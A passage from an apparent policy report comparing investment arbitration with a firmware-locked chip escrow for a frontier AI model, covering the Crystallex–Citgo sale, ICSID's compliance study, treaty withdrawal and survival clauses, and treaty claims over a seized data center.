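The sale took seven more years to arrange after the attachment. Under American sanctions, nobody could buy the shares without a US Treasury licence, and for years the US government protected Citgo to help the Venezuelan opposition, which had taken control of the company's management. Other creditors joined the case with claims of around $19 billion. In November 2025 Stark approved a sale to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott, for about $5.9 billion. Crystallex was first in line for the proceeds, but many other creditors would get little or nothing. The buyer still needed the Treasury licence, and the Venezuelan side appealed.

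The case shows that a creditor can reach a large commercial asset that a state holds through companies, if the asset is in a country with independent courts. But enforcement depended throughout on that country's foreign policy. An escrow that relied on chips in a third country would face the same problem, because that country's government might want to keep the chips running for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

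### How often states pay

Most awards get little attention because the state pays them. The Czech Republic paid a $355 million award even though the sum reportedly strained its budget, and Hungary promptly paid $76.2 million after losing a case in 2006.

The best figures come from ICSID's 2024 study, which covers 253 awards up to the end of 2021 that ordered one side to pay damages or legal costs. ICSID has no power to monitor compliance, so its staff searched public sources and asked the winners or their lawyers. They found out what had happened to 151 awards of damages. The results below are approximate because they are converted from the study's percentages.

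| Outcome | Awards |
|---|---|
| The loser paid voluntarily or the parties settled | 100 |
| The winner got paid after going to court | 8 |
| The winner went to court and got nothing | 3 |
| The winner went to court, with no known result yet | 36 |
| The winner had not tried to enforce the award | 4 |

ICSID's headline figure, that winners obtained satisfaction in 97% of cases (108 of 111), excludes the last two rows of the table. Out of all 151 awards, the rate is 72%. The eventual rate is probably in between, because some of the pending cases will succeed. But the excluded awards are mostly ones that states resisted. Of the 47 awards that winners took to court, only eight had led to payment by the time of the study. At least 15 of the pending cases came from disputes inside the EU.

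"Satisfaction" also doesn't necessarily mean payment in full. ICSID's definition of success includes settlements like the one Argentina reached in 2013. After Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002, dozens of foreign companies filed claims against it. Argentina lost many of them, but for years it insisted that the winners apply to its own courts for payment, which they refused to do. In 2012 the United States suspended trade preferences for Argentine goods over the unpaid awards. In October 2013 Argentina settled with five companies that it owed about $677 million under awards dating back as far as 2005. The companies accepted a discount of around 25% and took government bonds instead of cash.

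Smaller debts are less likely to be paid. Where a tribunal awarded only legal costs, the losing party (sometimes the investor) paid voluntarily or settled in 36% of 80 cases, and in 30% the winner had not tried to enforce the award. Suing abroad to collect a small debt can easily cost more than the debt itself.

Other researchers are less optimistic than ICSID. *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) examines 46 of the least-sued states. It questions the common assumption that states generally comply, and points to new studies that suggest otherwise. Quinn Emanuel cites a study of the most-sued states, which found that the number of unpaid awards and the total debt had almost doubled in a year, and ranked Venezuela, Spain, Russia and Ukraine as the least compliant. Neither group of states is typical, and many payments are confidential, so nobody has a reliable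 compliance figure for all investment awards. ICSID's study does not include Yukos or Crystallex, because those awards were not made under its convention.

States have several reasons to pay, including growing interest, the nuisance of having property seized, their credit rating and the wish to attract more investment. For an award of $76 million, these reasons easily outweigh the saving from default. They were not enough for Russia when it owed $50 billion. The leader in the running example would be more like Russia, since the model might be worth far more to it than its reputation among investors. So a compliance rate of 72% or 97% in ordinary commercial disputes is little evidence that the leader would honor an award over its most advanced AI.

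### Leaving, and the clause that outlives the treaty

A state can leave the ICSID Convention with six months' notice, as Venezuela did in 2012. Under Article 72, leaving does not affect obligations that arise from consent given before the notice arrived. Lawyers disagree about whether a state's offer of arbitration in an investment treaty counts as consent before an investor accepts it, or whether consent requires both sides. A state that leaves quickly might therefore escape claims that investors have not yet filed.

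Many investment treaties have a survival clause, which keeps protecting existing investments for a fixed period after a state leaves. Withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty takes effect after a year, and the treaty's survival clause then lasts another 20 years.

Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016. The oil company Rockhopper filed a claim the next year, after Italy refused it permission to drill off the Adriatic coast. A tribunal awarded it about €190 million in 2022, but an ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to Italy's departure. France, Germany and Poland left the treaty in 2023, and Britain and the EU in 2025, mainly because they thought it obstructed climate policy by protecting fossil fuels. On paper, existing investments in France remain protected until December 2043.

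In June 2024 the EU and 26 member states initialled an agreement stating that the survival clause does not, and never did, allow an investor from one member state to bring a claim against another. They argue that states wrote the rule and can agree on what it means. Investors reply that they relied on the clause when they invested, and that a promise is worth little if the governments that made it can cancel it together. Most tribunals have so far rejected the argument that EU law deprives them of jurisdiction, but courts inside the EU follow the Court of Justice.

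A survival clause therefore protects well against one government that changes its mind, but less well against a group of governments acting together. The same is true of AI chips that accept new firmware only if all the approvers sign it. For states this is mostly an advantage, because they can agree to correct a mistake. But a private company that had paid for a share of the escrowed computing power would want its own veto.

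### Arbitration and escrow compared

| Question | Investment arbitration | Technical escrow |
|---|---|---|
| What happens without the state's help? | A tribunal forms, hears the case and issues an award | Chips unlock on a date already in their firmware, if the firmware is still valid |
| Who still has to act? | A court has to order payment, and officials have to find and seize property | Custodians have to release key shares |
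| What does the winner get? | Money, often late or at a discount | The model or the computing power |
| What can the state block? | Seizure of its property at home, and of most of its property abroad | Shares and signatures within its reach, and access to hardware on its soil |
| What if it leaves the treaty? | Existing investments often stay protected for years | The lock stays closed or open as before, but inspections and updates may stop |

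The group in the running example could not use ICSID directly, because Article 25 covers only disputes between a state and a citizen or company of another state. A company from the group might bring a claim if it owned rights in the model and an investment treaty covered them. A tribunal might then order the leader to hand over the model, and the leader would have a duty to obey, but Article 54 requires other countries' courts to enforce only the payment of money.

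Arbitration is also slow. The Yukos tribunal took about nine years from setting out its procedure in 2005 to issuing its final awards in 2014, nearly twice as long as the escrow is supposed to last.

The two methods might work better together. A tribunal could make the necessary decision in year five about whether the group has kept its side of the bargain. The agreement could tell the custodians to release their key shares as soon as they receive a certified award, just as courts accept a certified copy of an ICSID award. ICSID's rules on empty tribunal seats and absent parties would keep the leader from stalling the decision. The winner would not have to search the world for assets to seize, such as Russian vodka brands, because the custodians would already have what it wanted. The tribunal would need a deadline of a few months, though, and enough custodians would still have to be out of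 the leader's reach.

The agreement could list the chips pledged as collateral and include a written waiver of immunity from execution for each one. That would settle in advance whether the chips serve a commercial purpose, which a government might otherwise dispute for years, especially if it sometimes used them for military work. The waiver would also need to cover seizure before a final award, or the leader could remove the chips while the case was pending.

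### Treaty claims over a seized data center

Arbitration is better suited to a private company whose data center the host state takes over. Quinn Emanuel's guide is marketing, so the firm has an interest in finding claims, but its basic point is sound. At least 2,608 investment agreements are in force, and depending on their wording, they can protect shares in the operating company, loans, land, intellectual property and permits. A police seizure of the kind described earlier would be direct expropriation. The firm considers indirect measures more likely, such as withdrawing a permit or restricting access to the power grid.

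Some of these claims have led to substantial payments. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.3 billion after Germany decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power faster, and settled for €1.425 billion in 2021. Windstream, a wind power developer, won only C$25.2 million after Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind farms despite an existing contract with the company.

A state that seizes AI chips would probably say it acted for national security. Many modern treaties contain an exception for essential security, and some let the state judge for itself whether the exception applies. Huawei's case against Sweden, which began in 2022, concerns Sweden's decision to keep the company's equipment out of its 5G networks on security grounds. The outcome may indicate how much freedom governments have in such cases. The chips' owner also has to arrange treaty protection early, because tribunals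 may reject a claim from a company that moves its legal home after a dispute becomes foreseeable.

If the host of the neutral data center seized the 10,000 chips, which cost $30,000 each, the owner might win $300 million. That would put real pressure on a small country that wanted more foreign investment. But if the host had also copied the model and valued it at several billion dollars, it could pay the award and still consider the seizure worthwhile.

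Compensation might also go to the wrong party. If a company from the leading state owned the chips, that company would have the claim against the host, even though the group had lost the computing power it was waiting for. The escrow agreement would have to require the owner to spend any compensation on replacement chips for the group.
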